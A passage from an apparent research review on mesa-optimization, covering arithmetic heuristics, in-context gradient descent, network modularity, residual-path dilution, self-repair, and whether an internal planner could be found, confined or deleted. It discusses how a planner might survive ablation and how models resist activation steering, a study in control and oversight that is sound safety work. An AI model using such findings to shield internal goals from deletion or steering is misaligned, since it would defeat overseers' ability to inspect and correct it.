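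This result bears only indirectly on optimizers, since the subtraction method taught in schools doesn't compare alternatives either. But it shows that hundreds of small rules can produce an ability even when a short exact method exists. However, the researchers identified the types of rule by eye, and the models they studied treat a number such as 226 as one token, which hides the digits that the school method needs.

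Later work found more organization than the word "bag" suggests. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread study, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92, the other uses the final digits 6 and 9 to compute that it ends in 5, and combining the results gives 95. One of the features for 6 and 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in journal citations, where the same kind of addition helped to predict the next number. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1.

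Other papers describe the mechanism differently. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) argues that language models work digit by digit, and *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) presents addition as trigonometry. These accounts may be compatible, because the rules could operate on representations with a regular mathematical structure. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes such a structure in many language models, whose representations of numbers break down into repeating waves. Heuristics remain a standard part of the explanation. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) starts from the same types of rule, and *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) adds that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model.

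### Gradient descent inside a model

Language models can often learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. One explanation is that the model runs a learning procedure of its own. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) studied the simple case of transformers trained on random linear regression problems, such as fitting a straight line to points. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), an overview of the subject, the paper found that a transformer with the best possible weights carries out one step of a variant of gradient descent, and each extra layer can add another step. Such a network would contain an optimizer whose objective is a low error on the examples.

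Researchers disagree about whether ordinary language models do the same. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) challenged the generalization from small, specially trained transformers to general ones, and *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) is part of the same debate. On a rival account, the model performs a kind of statistical inference about which task the examples come from. Even if the gradient descent account is right, Taufeeque and colleagues don't count fitting a line as agentic, because it involves no actions in the world.

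### How the predictions have fared

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicted that search would not sit in a distinct module and that networks would not apply one search procedure repeatedly. The Sokoban planner fits the first prediction, because it spans all three layers and most of the channels, but conflicts with the second, because the same kernels extend routes on every pass. The post said, however, that its arguments would need rethinking for networks that feed results back into the same layers, as this one does, so networks without such loops are a better test. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without loops, and other researchers have found look-ahead in the chess network Leela. Planning evidently doesn't require loops, but these findings don't show that those networks repeat a single procedure from layer to layer.

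The argument that gradient descent doesn't select for search depended on the resources needed to evaluate many candidates. The Sokoban network saves many of those resources by extending many routes at once and using the same small kernels on every square. Its task also favors search, since the network was trained on 900,000 different levels and the post includes an exception for problems like random mazes.

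*Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicted that language models would use different circuits for chess and for Go, and the evidence on other tasks points the same way. Hanna and Ameisen found separate mechanisms for choosing articles and completing couplets, and concluded that planning abilities develop piecemeal. Maar and colleagues found that the heads that carry rhymes contribute little when the model answers questions. If this pattern holds in stronger models, they would have many narrow planning subroutines rather than a general one that could take over an imitator. The arithmetic results are consistent with the prediction that heuristics make most of a language model's decisions in chess, but they don't test it. None of these studies tests the prediction about knapsack problems.

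The post also predicted that planning ability would increase gradually. Among the Qwen-3 models that ever produced "an", success with it rose smoothly with model size. But in Gemma-3, patching the line break had essentially no effect in the models with 1, 4 and 12 billion weights and a large effect in the one with 27 billion. A particular planning mechanism can therefore appear between one model size and the next, even if overall planning ability grows gradually.

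## Are the parts of a trained network separate from one another?

Confining a planner could keep it from steering a whole network. In 2003 Wei Dai suggested stopping a system's internal agents from passing ideas to one another. Researchers today could try to delete a planning circuit, or cut its connections to everything except the parts needed for its useful task. Both measures require a set of components that plan and do little else, with few enough connections to the rest of the network that someone could find and block them. If the same neurons also help the network parse sentences or apply heuristics, deleting the planner would damage those abilities.

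### Two meanings of "separate"

A network has structural modularity to the extent that its neurons fall into groups with strong connections inside each group and few or weak connections between groups. It has functional modularity to the extent that removing a group harms one ability but not the others. Researchers can measure structural modularity from the weights alone, but to measure functional modularity they have to remove groups (ablation) and test which abilities the network loses.

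Suppose six neurons in the tic-tac-toe network form two chains. A, B and C belong to the search, and D, E and F to the corner rule. The strength of a connection is the size of its weight, ignoring the sign:

| Connection | Strength |
|---|---|
| A–B and D–E | 4 each |
| B–C and E–F | 5 each |
| B–F (the only link between the chains) | 2 |

One structural measure, the normalized cut, takes each group in turn and divides the strength of the connections that leave it by the total strength at its neurons. In the search group, A has a total of 4, B has 4 + 5 + 2 = 11, and C has 5, which makes 20. Only the link of strength 2 leaves the group. The corner-rule group also has a total of 20, so the normalized cut is

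2/20 + 2/20 = 0.2.

Dividing by the number of groups gives 0.1, so on average 10% of a group's connection strength crosses its border.

Newman's *Q*, another common measure, compares the share of connection strength inside the groups with the share expected by chance. Here, 18 of the total strength of 20 lies inside the groups, a share of 0.9. Each group has half of all the connection ends, so a random connection would have both ends in the same group with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. *Q* is the difference, 0.4. It would be 0 if the groups were no better than chance and 0.5 if no connections linked the two chains.

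These chains are quite separate by either measure, but the one link between them may still matter a great deal. If F adds the corner rule's bonus to the logits and the weight from B is negative, the search can switch the rule off through that link. Lange, Rolnick and Kording note in *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) that even extremely sparse connections between modules don't guarantee that the modules do separate jobs.

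Lange and colleagues also found that the groups depend on what counts as similar. They sorted the neurons of small networks by the inputs each neuron responds to, and then by its effect on the output. The two methods consistently produced different groups. A group containing all the neurons that respond to a certain board position might therefore include only some of the neurons that determine the move.

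### Early measurements of structure

Filan, Hod and colleagues (2020), in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, applied the normalized cut to small image classifiers. They trained each network, pruned away 90% of its weights, and used an algorithm to divide the neurons into four groups. For comparison, they shuffled the weights within each layer 320 times and repeated the measurement after each shuffle. All ten networks trained on pictures of clothing divided more cleanly than all of their shuffled copies. The same was true of seven of the ten networks trained on handwritten digits, but only one of the ten trained on a harder set of photographs.

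The differences were small. In the clothing networks, about 47% of a group's connection strength crossed its border, compared with 50% after shuffling and roughly 60% in networks that had not been trained or pruned. Dropout, a training method that randomly switches neurons off, lowered the figure to 43%. The paper describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". If a planner had occupied one of those groups, nearly half of its connection strength would have led outside the group.

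In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) extended the comparison to large image classifiers, which also divided more cleanly than nearly all their shuffled copies. They also trained small networks to look at two digits side by side and give the last digit of their sum. A network could do this by processing the digits separately and combining the results at the end. Relative to their shuffled copies, these networks were more modular than networks that saw two examples of the same digit, but in absolute terms they were not. Even a task with an obvious division therefore did not produce a cleanly divided network.

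*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such groups of neurons do anything distinctive by removing them one at a time and comparing the damage with that from removing random groups of the same size in the same layer. More of the groups were unusually important than chance would predict, but in some networks the average group mattered no more than a random one. The weights are therefore a weak guide to which neurons work together. Recent studies of language models mostly start from the neurons' activity or their effect on the output instead.

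### Specialized neurons in language models

The strongest evidence for functional modularity comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026). They gave six models, with 24 to 123 billion weights, 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =".

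Each neuron's score was the difference in its activity between the two problems, multiplied by the sensitivity of the model's answer to that neuron. A neuron scores highly only if its activity changes with the problem and also affects the answer. The top 0.1% for each task contained about 1,300 to 2,500 neurons, depending on the model.

Then, while the model worked on problems from a different task, the researchers gave those neurons the activity they would have had on each problem's near-twin. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

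| Domain of the chosen neurons | Fall on other tasks in that domain | Fall on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant. As a check, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2, a much smaller and older model that can do the language tasks but not the others. In GPT-2, language was separate from everything else, but the three kinds of reasoning were not clearly separate from one another. This suggests that the division between kinds of reasoning depends on being able to solve the problems and doesn't come from their vocabulary alone.

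If a planner were this specialized, researchers could find it by comparing pairs of problems that require different plans, and could interfere with it while doing little harm to unrelated abilities. But they would have to look beyond the neurons in each layer's feed-forward part, the only components this study covered, because the rhyme plans in Gemma models depend on attention heads.

### Six families of experts

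Many recent language models are mixtures of experts. In each layer, the feed-forward part consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. This design looks modular, since some experts might handle math and others Arabic.

In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) tested this on Command A+, a Cohere model with 218 billion weights. Its router picks 8 of 128 experts for each token, and one more expert is always on. The researchers chose six families of 16 experts each, based on the kinds of text the router favored them for. They recorded their hypotheses, then blocked the router from using one family at a time.

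A family counted as a module if it passed two tests. First, removing it had to raise the model's error on the family's own kind of text clearly more than removing 16 random experts did. Second, the largest effect of removing it on any other language (or, for a skill, any other skill) had to be at most a third of the effect on its own. The researchers applied a looser rule, which used the measured values directly, and a stricter one, which allowed for sampling error. The table gives the rise in error in nats. A rise of 1.80 means that the model typically gives the correct next token about a sixth of the probability it gave before.

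| Family | Rise on its own text | Largest rise elsewhere | Looser rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.43 (English) | module | module |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.43 (Arabic) | module | not a module |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.37 (English) | not a module | not a module |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.17 (math) | not a module | not a module |
| Math | 0.37 | 0.08 (general reasoning) | module | not a module |
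| General reasoning | 0.10 | – | not a module | not a module |

Only Arabic passed both rules. Three families passed the looser rule, but that count could easily have been two or four, because Spanish passed by 0.002 nats and code failed by 0.009. Every family except general reasoning did more damage than random experts. The other families that failed did so because the damage spread, or because the researchers could not rule out that it did.

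Salomone and colleagues checked that their method could detect separate families at all by applying it to another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and recovered groups that earlier researchers had reported. But their comparison is of which experts the router uses, so it doesn't establish that removing those groups would have selective effects.

If a planner were spread over experts the way math and code seem to be, blocking those experts would weaken the planner but also damage other skills that use them. The planner's results could also reach those skills through the shared experts.

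### How both results can be true

The two studies removed very different shares of the network. One removed 16 of the 128 experts in a layer (12.5%), while Han and colleagues removed 0.1% of the neurons. When Han and colleagues raised this to 5% in one model, the damage within a domain rose from 18.3 to 43.0 points, and the damage outside it rose by a larger factor, from 2.0 to 16.6. At 5%, the outside damage is 39% of the inside damage. This would fail the one-third rule that Salomone and colleagues used, even though their rule applies to the worst case and these figures are averages. The most specialized neurons are few, and those ranked just below them contribute more to other domains.

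An expert is also a coarser unit than a neuron, because removing one removes all its neurons. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) labeled hundreds of experts and found that they mostly do narrow jobs, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, rather than covering a whole subject such as biology. A family of "math experts" may therefore be a collection of small operations, some of which other subjects also need. Han and colleagues chose their 0.1% of neurons from anywhere in the feed-forward layers, by estimated effect on the answer. The expert families were defined by routing statistics, which did not predict how selective a family would be.

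The results also depend on the text used for testing. The near-identical pairs are designed to hide machinery that both prompts use. A neuron that helps the model read any subtraction problem is about equally active on "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =", so its score is close to zero, and swapping its activity between the two would change almost nothing. Ordinary text has no matching prompt to compare against, so removing an expert also removes whatever it contributes to reading in general. Even the choice of ordinary text can change the result. The Spanish family looked clearly selective on one collection of passages, but on Wikipedia articles, removing it also harmed performance on Arabic.

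How separate a network's parts appear depends partly on how researchers measure the damage from removing one. When Salomone and colleagues measured the probability a model assigned to correct solutions, removing its math experts seemed to harm mainly math. But when the model had to answer questions, its score fell by 16 points on a math test and 11 on a general one. Those tests had only 25 and 80 questions, so the figures are rough. Still, the difference between the two measures makes sense if math and general reasoning share steps that a model needs only when it has to work out an answer.

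The 25.9-point fall also depends on the type of intervention. Giving a neuron its activity from a problem with a different answer pushes the model toward that answer, which does more harm than removing the neuron. In the model where Han and colleagues compared methods, doing this to the formal-reasoning neurons reduced accuracy within their domain by 32.9 points, while setting them to zero reduced it by only 6.2. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy in other domains by 0.7 points, so the neurons were still selective. But most of the ability survived without them, either because it already depended mostly on other neurons or because other neurons compensated for the loss.

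The two results are compatible because a network can have small sets of highly specialized neurons and many more shared ones. If a planner had this structure, its specialized neurons would make it easy to detect and might be a good place to disrupt it, but deleting them could still leave most of the planner working.

### Languages, code and school subjects

*Decodable but Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) used the same method on two kinds of domain, in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. It looked for neurons with more than 60% of their activity in one of four domains. When the domains were groups of school subjects, such as biomedical science and the humanities, it found none among 939,008 neurons. Removing the neurons that most favored one group also considerably harmed performance on the others. Yet a simple probe could identify a question's subject from the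 models' activity with more than 85% accuracy.

For English, Spanish, Chinese and code, around 1% of neurons passed the 60% threshold, and the four sets of most selective neurons barely overlapped. Removing one set raised the error on the corresponding language or code by an average of 1.8 to 3.4 nats, depending on the model, but hardly changed the error on the other three.

Armstrong and colleagues attribute the contrast to the training text. Chinese and English use different tokens, so training on one mostly doesn't change the neurons used for the other, whereas biology and physics questions share most of their words and grammar. This explanation fits the result for Arabic in Command A+, but it fits less well with Han and colleagues' finding that physical and social problems relied on largely different neurons even though both were in English. Han and colleagues studied larger models and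 used different methods. Armstrong and colleagues selected neurons by how active they were, and acknowledge that this may miss some important ones.

In a further test, the code neurons looked much less separate. Removing them lowered the models' scores on math word problems by 16 to 24 points more than removing random neurons did, even though the problems were in English. Removing the English neurons had little effect on these scores in two of the three models. The code neurons had looked separate earlier because the first test covered only three other domains, none of them math. A claim that a part is separate therefore holds only for the abilities tested.

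Some methods can't test whether modules are separate because they assume it. *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) doesn't specify the modules' functions in advance, but its algorithm assigns every neuron to exactly one module. It would produce non-overlapping modules even in a network where every neuron served several functions.

The school-subject result suggests that a planner could be hard to confine. Even if a probe can read a plan from a network's activity, and the plan affects what the network does, there may be no set of neurons that researchers could remove to eliminate only the planning.

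### Where a planner would fit

None of these studies looked for a planner. Their domains are types of text and question, and a network might plan in any of them. If it has a different planning routine for each kind of task, as the work on rhymes and articles suggests, each routine could be among the neurons specialized for that task. Removing the routine for code might then leave social reasoning intact, though it would probably impair math.

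A general planner that serves many tasks is more likely to use shared machinery. Salomone and colleagues suspect that languages separate more easily than skills because a language mostly depends on which words appear, while math, code and general reasoning are computations with steps in common. This is only a conjecture, because it rests on one model in which two of the three languages also failed the stricter rule. But the link between code and math is some evidence for it, and planning is also a computation.

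Sharing neurons would give a planner more ways to influence the rest of the network, because its results would already be in places that other abilities use. It would also give heuristics more ways to influence the planner. Sharing alone doesn't determine which influences the other more.

If many abilities depended on one central planner, removing the most widely used parts of the network should make performance collapse. In Command A+, Salomone and colleagues blocked up to 32 of the experts that the router used most evenly across domains. The score on a general test fell gradually, by a total of about 11 points. This is some evidence that those experts don't contain an indispensable planner. However, the router replaces a blocked expert with another one, and a planner could also be in the attention heads, which the experiment left intact.

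Maar and colleagues' finding about rhyme-carrying heads is the closest thing to a direct test, and it suggests that one narrow planning mechanism is fairly separate from question answering.

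## Do residual connections dilute a single circuit?

Even a planner with its own neurons has to act through the residual stream, where its output is added to many others. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) gave an influential reason to think that no single part of a residual network matters much. They studied image classifiers, but transformers have the same kind of residual connections.

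### Counting the paths

Veit and colleagues divide a network into blocks of a few layers. Each block reads the running total *y*, computes some function *f* of it and adds the result. With three blocks,

*y*₁ = *y*₀ + *f*₁(*y*₀)

*y*₂ = *y*₁ + *f*₂(*y*₁)

*y*₃ = *y*₂ + *f*₃(*y*₂).

Substituting the first two lines into the third gives

*y*₃ = *y*₀ + *f*₁(*y*₀) + *f*₂(*y*₀ + *f*₁(*y*₀)) + *f*₃(*y*₀ + *f*₁(*y*₀) + *f*₂(*y*₀ + *f*₁(*y*₀))).

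The input *y*₀ appears eight times in this expression, once for each path from the input to the output. A path can go through each block or skip it, so three blocks give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths, and *n* blocks give 2ⁿ. A network without residual connections has only one path, *f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁(*y*₀))).

To find out whether the paths depend on one another, Veit and colleagues deleted parts of trained networks. In VGG, a classifier without residual connections, deleting any one layer reduced performance to chance. In a residual network with 54 blocks, deleting one block removes half the paths, but for most blocks this barely changed the error. Deleting one of the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution had a larger but still modest effect. Deleting ten blocks raised the error from about 6% to about 20%, and deleting 20 severely degraded performance. Reordering the blocks also raised the error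 gradually. Veit and colleagues compare the residual network to an ensemble, a group of separate models that vote on the answer, which gets slightly worse with each member it loses.

They also measured which paths carry the gradient, the signal that gradient descent uses to change the weights. It shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of blocks it passes through. A typical path goes through about 27 of the 54 blocks, but almost all of the gradient comes from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, and these are only 0.45% of all paths. When they trained a network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at a time, which favors short paths, it did as well as the full network (5.96% error, compared with 6.10%).

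Suppose an optimizing circuit in this network needs ten particular blocks. Half of all paths go through any one of them, half of those go through a second, and so on, so the share that goes through all ten is 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 path in 1,024. If every path affected the output equally, the other 1,023 would together have far more influence than that one.

But the deletion experiment gives a reason to doubt that all paths contribute equally. Deleting ten blocks leaves 2⁴⁴ of the 2⁵⁴ paths, or 1 in 1,024. (The paper gives the factor as roughly 10⁻⁶, but 2⁻¹⁰ is about 10⁻³.) The network lost 99.9% of its paths and still classified about 80% of the images correctly. Veit and colleagues explain this by noting that deletion mostly removes long paths. By their formula, about 34% of the paths through 5 blocks survive, compared with 1.5% of those through 17 and 0.04% of those through 27.

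### Why a path count doesn't measure influence

A simple case shows how unequal paths can be. Suppose each of three blocks multiplies its input by a number *w* and adds the result to the running total. The output is then

*y*₃ = (1 + *w*₁)(1 + *w*₂)(1 + *w*₃) *y*₀,

which expands into eight terms, one for each path. If all three numbers are 0.1, the path that skips every block supplies 1 of the total of 1.331, or 75%. If *w*₁ and *w*₂ are 10 and *w*₃ is 0.1, the path through just the first two blocks supplies 100 of 133.1, which is also 75%. Both networks have eight paths, and in both a single path dominates, but which one it is depends on the weights.

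Real blocks are not this simple. In *On residual network depth* (2025), Dherin and Munn worked out the expansion for blocks of a more general kind, with each block's output multiplied by a factor λ:

*y*ₙ = *y*₀ + λ Σ *f*ᵢ(*y*₀) + λ² Σ *f*ⱼ′(*y*₀) *f*ᵢ(*y*₀) + …

The first sum has one term for each block, and the second has one for each pair in which block *i* comes before block *j*. Here *f*ⱼ′ is the derivative of block *j*'s output with respect to its input. A small λ shrinks terms that involve many blocks the most, which weakens a ten-block circuit far more than its path count does. Large derivatives can have the opposite effect.

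The derivatives also show why voting is a poor comparison. Members of an ensemble don't affect one another's votes, but a block's output is part of the input to every later block. A search circuit could therefore switch off a later heuristic, as in the example of the two chains of neurons, and so change the output by much more than it adds directly.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights whether statements were true. They then replaced the activity of selected neurons with the activity those neurons would have had on a matching statement with the opposite answer. In Llama 3 8B, changing one neuron removed 53% of the margin between the right and wrong answers. In each of the other three models, changing two neurons removed 54% to 57%. This is only one narrow task, but the result shows that residual connections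 don't always dilute small components.

The length of the influential paths can also change during training. Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, modeled residual networks with equations from the physics of disordered magnets. In their model, the dominant paths go through a fraction β/(1 + β) of the layers, where β increases with the overall scale of the weights. With a common way of setting the starting weights, this fraction begins below one half and rises as training increases the factors that scale each layer's output. Littwin and Wolf say that some of their simplifying assumptions don't hold in real networks, but they did observe the scaling factors growing in a small one. If the theory is roughly right, a circuit that needs many blocks could start out weak and gain influence later. The measurements by Veit and colleagues don't count against a ten-block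 circuit, since ten is within their range of 5 to 17.

Average accuracy can also hide a circuit's influence. Suppose a search determines the output on one input in 1,000 and does nothing on the rest. Deleting it would lower accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) replaced layers of GPT-2 Medium with copies of other layers and measured how much the predictions changed on 100 prompts. For the most similar pair, layers 4 and 5, the average change was 0.036 nats, but the largest was 0.25. Garcia attributes such differences to prompts with unusual token distributions.

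### Layers that language models can do without

Language models also tolerate a good deal of rearrangement of their layers. In *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025) shuffled layers 15 to 25 of the 32 layers in Llama 2 7B. The model's perplexity, a measure of error, rose from 6.2 to 9.1, which means the typical probability it gave to the correct next token fell from about 16% to 11%. Running neighboring layers in parallel pairs, from layer 4 to layer 29, did about the same damage. Removing stretches of layers did serious harm with fewer layers affected.

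Shuffling layers should disrupt a search that proposes a move in one layer and evaluates it in the next. The result therefore suggests that the model seldom relies on such a search in those layers when it processes ordinary text. The model could still use one on rarer inputs.

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) presents a modern form of the dilution argument. It finds that a language model's error falls in inverse proportion to its depth, and explains this by averaging. If many layers make similar estimates with different mistakes, the mistakes partly cancel, and one layer that pushes the output in a different direction has little effect. However, the paper notes that predicting facts requires two groups of layers with different functions, and that averaging can happen within each group. Averaging would not cancel the contribution of a planner that no other layer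 resembles, though other layers could still outweigh it.

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), Csordás, Manning and Potts skipped one layer at a time while Llama 3.1 70B processed math word problems. They recorded the largest change in each later layer's contribution, not the average, because the model might need some layers only rarely. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network changed the later layers' contributions only a little. It also had almost no effect on how the model processed later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. Yet layers in the second half mattered about as much as earlier ones for the current prediction, which they seem mostly to refine.

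Later layers contribute less partly because their additions are diluted. The residual stream grows as layers add to it, so an addition of a given size changes it proportionally less later on. Training could compensate by giving later layers larger weights, but most training includes weight decay, which discourages this by penalizing large weights.

A planner in the second half of such a network could therefore change the next token but would have trouble passing a plan directly to later tokens. In normal use, it could still affect them indirectly, because each token the model chooses becomes part of its input and can change everything that follows. The experiment excluded this effect by using fixed text.

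Csordás and colleagues found no sign that the model used more of its depth on harder problems. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that the share of layers a model effectively uses stays about the same across task difficulty and model size, and doesn't increase when the model is trained to reason at length. Both results are evidence against a search that uses more layers when a problem requires looking further ahead. They don't rule out a search of fixed depth, or one the model carries out by writing down its reasoning.

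### The test affects the verdict

Whether a layer seems redundant depends on how researchers test it. Garcia compared a test that overwrites one layer with a copy of another and a test that swaps two layers. In Qwen3-8B, deleting layers chosen by the swap test did several times less damage than deleting layers chosen by the copy test. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two tests worked equally well for choosing which layers to delete. The order of two layers can therefore matter little even when neither layer can replace the other.

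The kind of task matters even more for planning. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) compared ways of scoring the same exam after removing layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. Removing middle and deep layers caused substantial losses when the models had to write out answers. Comparing the probabilities of the answer options gave different results. According to *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), models can lose 20% to 25% of their layers and keep more than 80% of their accuracy on classification tasks. They lose much more of their ability to generate reasoning, and further training restores little of it. A planner would probably be most useful on tasks that require many steps, so multiple-choice tests could easily make its layers look dispensable.

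### Self-repair

Deleting a component can also understate its influence because other components partly compensate for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. For example, GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A few attention heads copy the name to the output, and if researchers remove them, backup heads do some of the copying.

The backups are hard to find by deleting one head at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) scored each head in GPT-2 small by the effect of removing it, then checked how well the scores distinguished eight known backups from other heads. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, removing heads from the intact model gave 0.60, and removing them after the three main copying heads were already gone gave 0.94. Deleting parts one at a time could miss a backup planner in the same way.

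McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model that was completing statements of fact. They compared a layer's direct effect, which is what it adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with how far that logit falls when the layer is removed. When they disabled an attention layer, a later one often added more to the logit, and late feed-forward layers, which normally reduce it, reduced it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these changes made up for about 70% of the lost direct effect. Some researchers had suspected that models learn self-repair from training with dropout, but DeepMind had trained this model without it.

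Self-repair is far from reliable. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads in several models on ordinary training text. On average the repair was incomplete, and it varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overshot, so the model did better without the head. Part of the apparent repair came from rescaling. Before computing the logits, a model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves the other contributions larger. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimated that this alone made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect.

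Rushing and Nanda suggest that many components may work by improving on the model's current guess. If an early head leaves a job undone, a later head that can do the same job does it. But they note evidence against this as a general account. Induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern, don't seem to have replacements, and some jobs may be too complex or demanding for several heads to learn.

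### Would self-repair restore an optimizing part or counteract it?

Ahmad and colleagues offer an explanation in which nothing switches on after the damage. Some components already oppose a signal in the intact model, and removing the signal removes their reason to oppose it. They call these components counterweights. To test the idea, they varied the strength of the true-or-false signal, λ, from 1 (intact) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much each later component supported the right answer. The relationship was close to a straight line:

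support = *a* + γλ.

A negative γ marks a counterweight. A backup that switches on only after a loss should instead stay flat and then jump. Of the 81 later components examined, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. These proportions may not be typical, because the components were selected for having connections to words such as "true" and "false" that were readable from the weights.

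A backup would preserve an optimizing part's influence after the part is removed, while a counterweight reduces that influence even when the part is present. In the losing-corner position in tic-tac-toe, for example, the corner rule adds 2 to each corner's logit, and the search might add 3 to each edge's. One version of the network could have a counterweight that cancels half of whatever the search adds. Another could have a backup that adds 1.5 to each edge's logit only if the search is missing.

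| Network | Edge logit and move with the search | Edge logit and move without it |
|---|---|---|
| With a counterweight | 1.5, losing corner | 0, losing corner |
| With a backup | 3, edge | 1.5, losing corner |

The search determines the move in the network with a backup but is overruled in the one with a counterweight. In both, the search directly adds 3 to the edge's logit and removing it lowers that logit by 1.5, so the self-repair looks the same from these two numbers alone. Measuring the response at intermediate strengths, as Ahmad and colleagues did, could distinguish the two networks.

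Counterweights may also be weaker in larger models. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied the Mary-and-John task in six Pythia models, which were trained on the same text in the same order. They disabled enough copying heads in each model to remove a similar amount of direct support for the right name. Both columns of the table are in logits.

| Model size (weights) | Direct support removed | Fall in the right name's lead |
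|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 |

The three smallest models made up for slightly more than the whole loss, while the largest made up for only about a third of it. One cause was that the heads that normally suppress the predicted name canceled less support in the largest model even before any damage. They subtracted an amount equal to about 25% of the right name's lead in the smallest model and 5% in the largest. If planning circuits followed the same pattern, larger models would dilute them less, and removing them would have a more visible effect. But this is one simple copying task, and even the 12-billion-weight model is small by current standards. That model also still had backups, since the loss grew by another 0.30 logits when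 Gupta and colleagues kept selected heads from responding.

Self-repair may restore the output without restoring the search. Heuristics that fill in for a missing search give their own moves, which match the search's moves in some positions but not in the losing-corner position. Restoring the search's move there would require a second search, or at least a rule that gives the same answer. A search that spans several layers also seems like the kind of resource-intensive computation that Rushing and Nanda expect a model not to duplicate.

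A network might also resist an aim that conflicts with its current task. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models off topic by changing their internal activity as they wrote. In 3.8% of cases, Llama 3.3 70B interrupted itself with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the topic while the steering continued. Smaller models did this less often. Switching off 26 features linked to staying on topic reduced the rate of repeated attempts by 25%, so the resistance depended partly on identifiable components. McKenzie and colleagues warn that it could also interfere with helpful steering, because the model can't distinguish it from unhelpful steering.

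The rest of the network would counteract an optimizing part that developed during training less than it counteracts this artificial push, because the other components would have learned alongside that part and would not correct for its usual contribution. If researchers tried to suppress that contribution by steering, the network could counteract the steering and help preserve the optimizing part's influence.

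## How much of the output can one circuit control?

Suppose a network has to choose between two options, A and B. Its heuristics together put A's logit *h* above B's, and an optimizing circuit adds *c* to B's. The network then picks B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(*h* − *c*)),

where exp(*x*) means *e* to the power of *x*. For a circuit that adds 1, a near tie and a clear lead compare as follows:

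| Heuristics' lead for A | Chance of B without the circuit | Chance of B with the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 62% |
| 3 | 5% | 12% |

In both cases the circuit multiplies the odds of B by *e*, or about 2.7. But if the network always takes the higher-scoring option, the circuit changes the network's choice only in the near tie. The circuit's control over such a network therefore depends on how often the heuristics are nearly tied.

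*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) measured leads of this kind in GPT-2 small. On the Mary-and-John task, the right name led the wrong one by 3.55 logits on average, and the wrong name came out ahead 0.7% of the time. Adding a sentence that repeated the right name, such as "Mary had a good day", cut the average lead to 1.23 and put the wrong name ahead 23.4% of the time. If the leads follow a bell curve in both cases, a circuit that added 1 to the wrong name's logit would raise that rate from 0.7% to about 4% in the original sentences and from 23.4% to about 45% in the altered ones.

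A circuit that also weakens the heuristics has a larger effect. Suppose the heuristics put A's logit 3 ahead of B's. If the circuit halves that lead and adds 1 to B's logit, A is only 0.5 ahead and B's probability is 38%, compared with 12% if the circuit only adds the 1.

### Measuring a circuit's share

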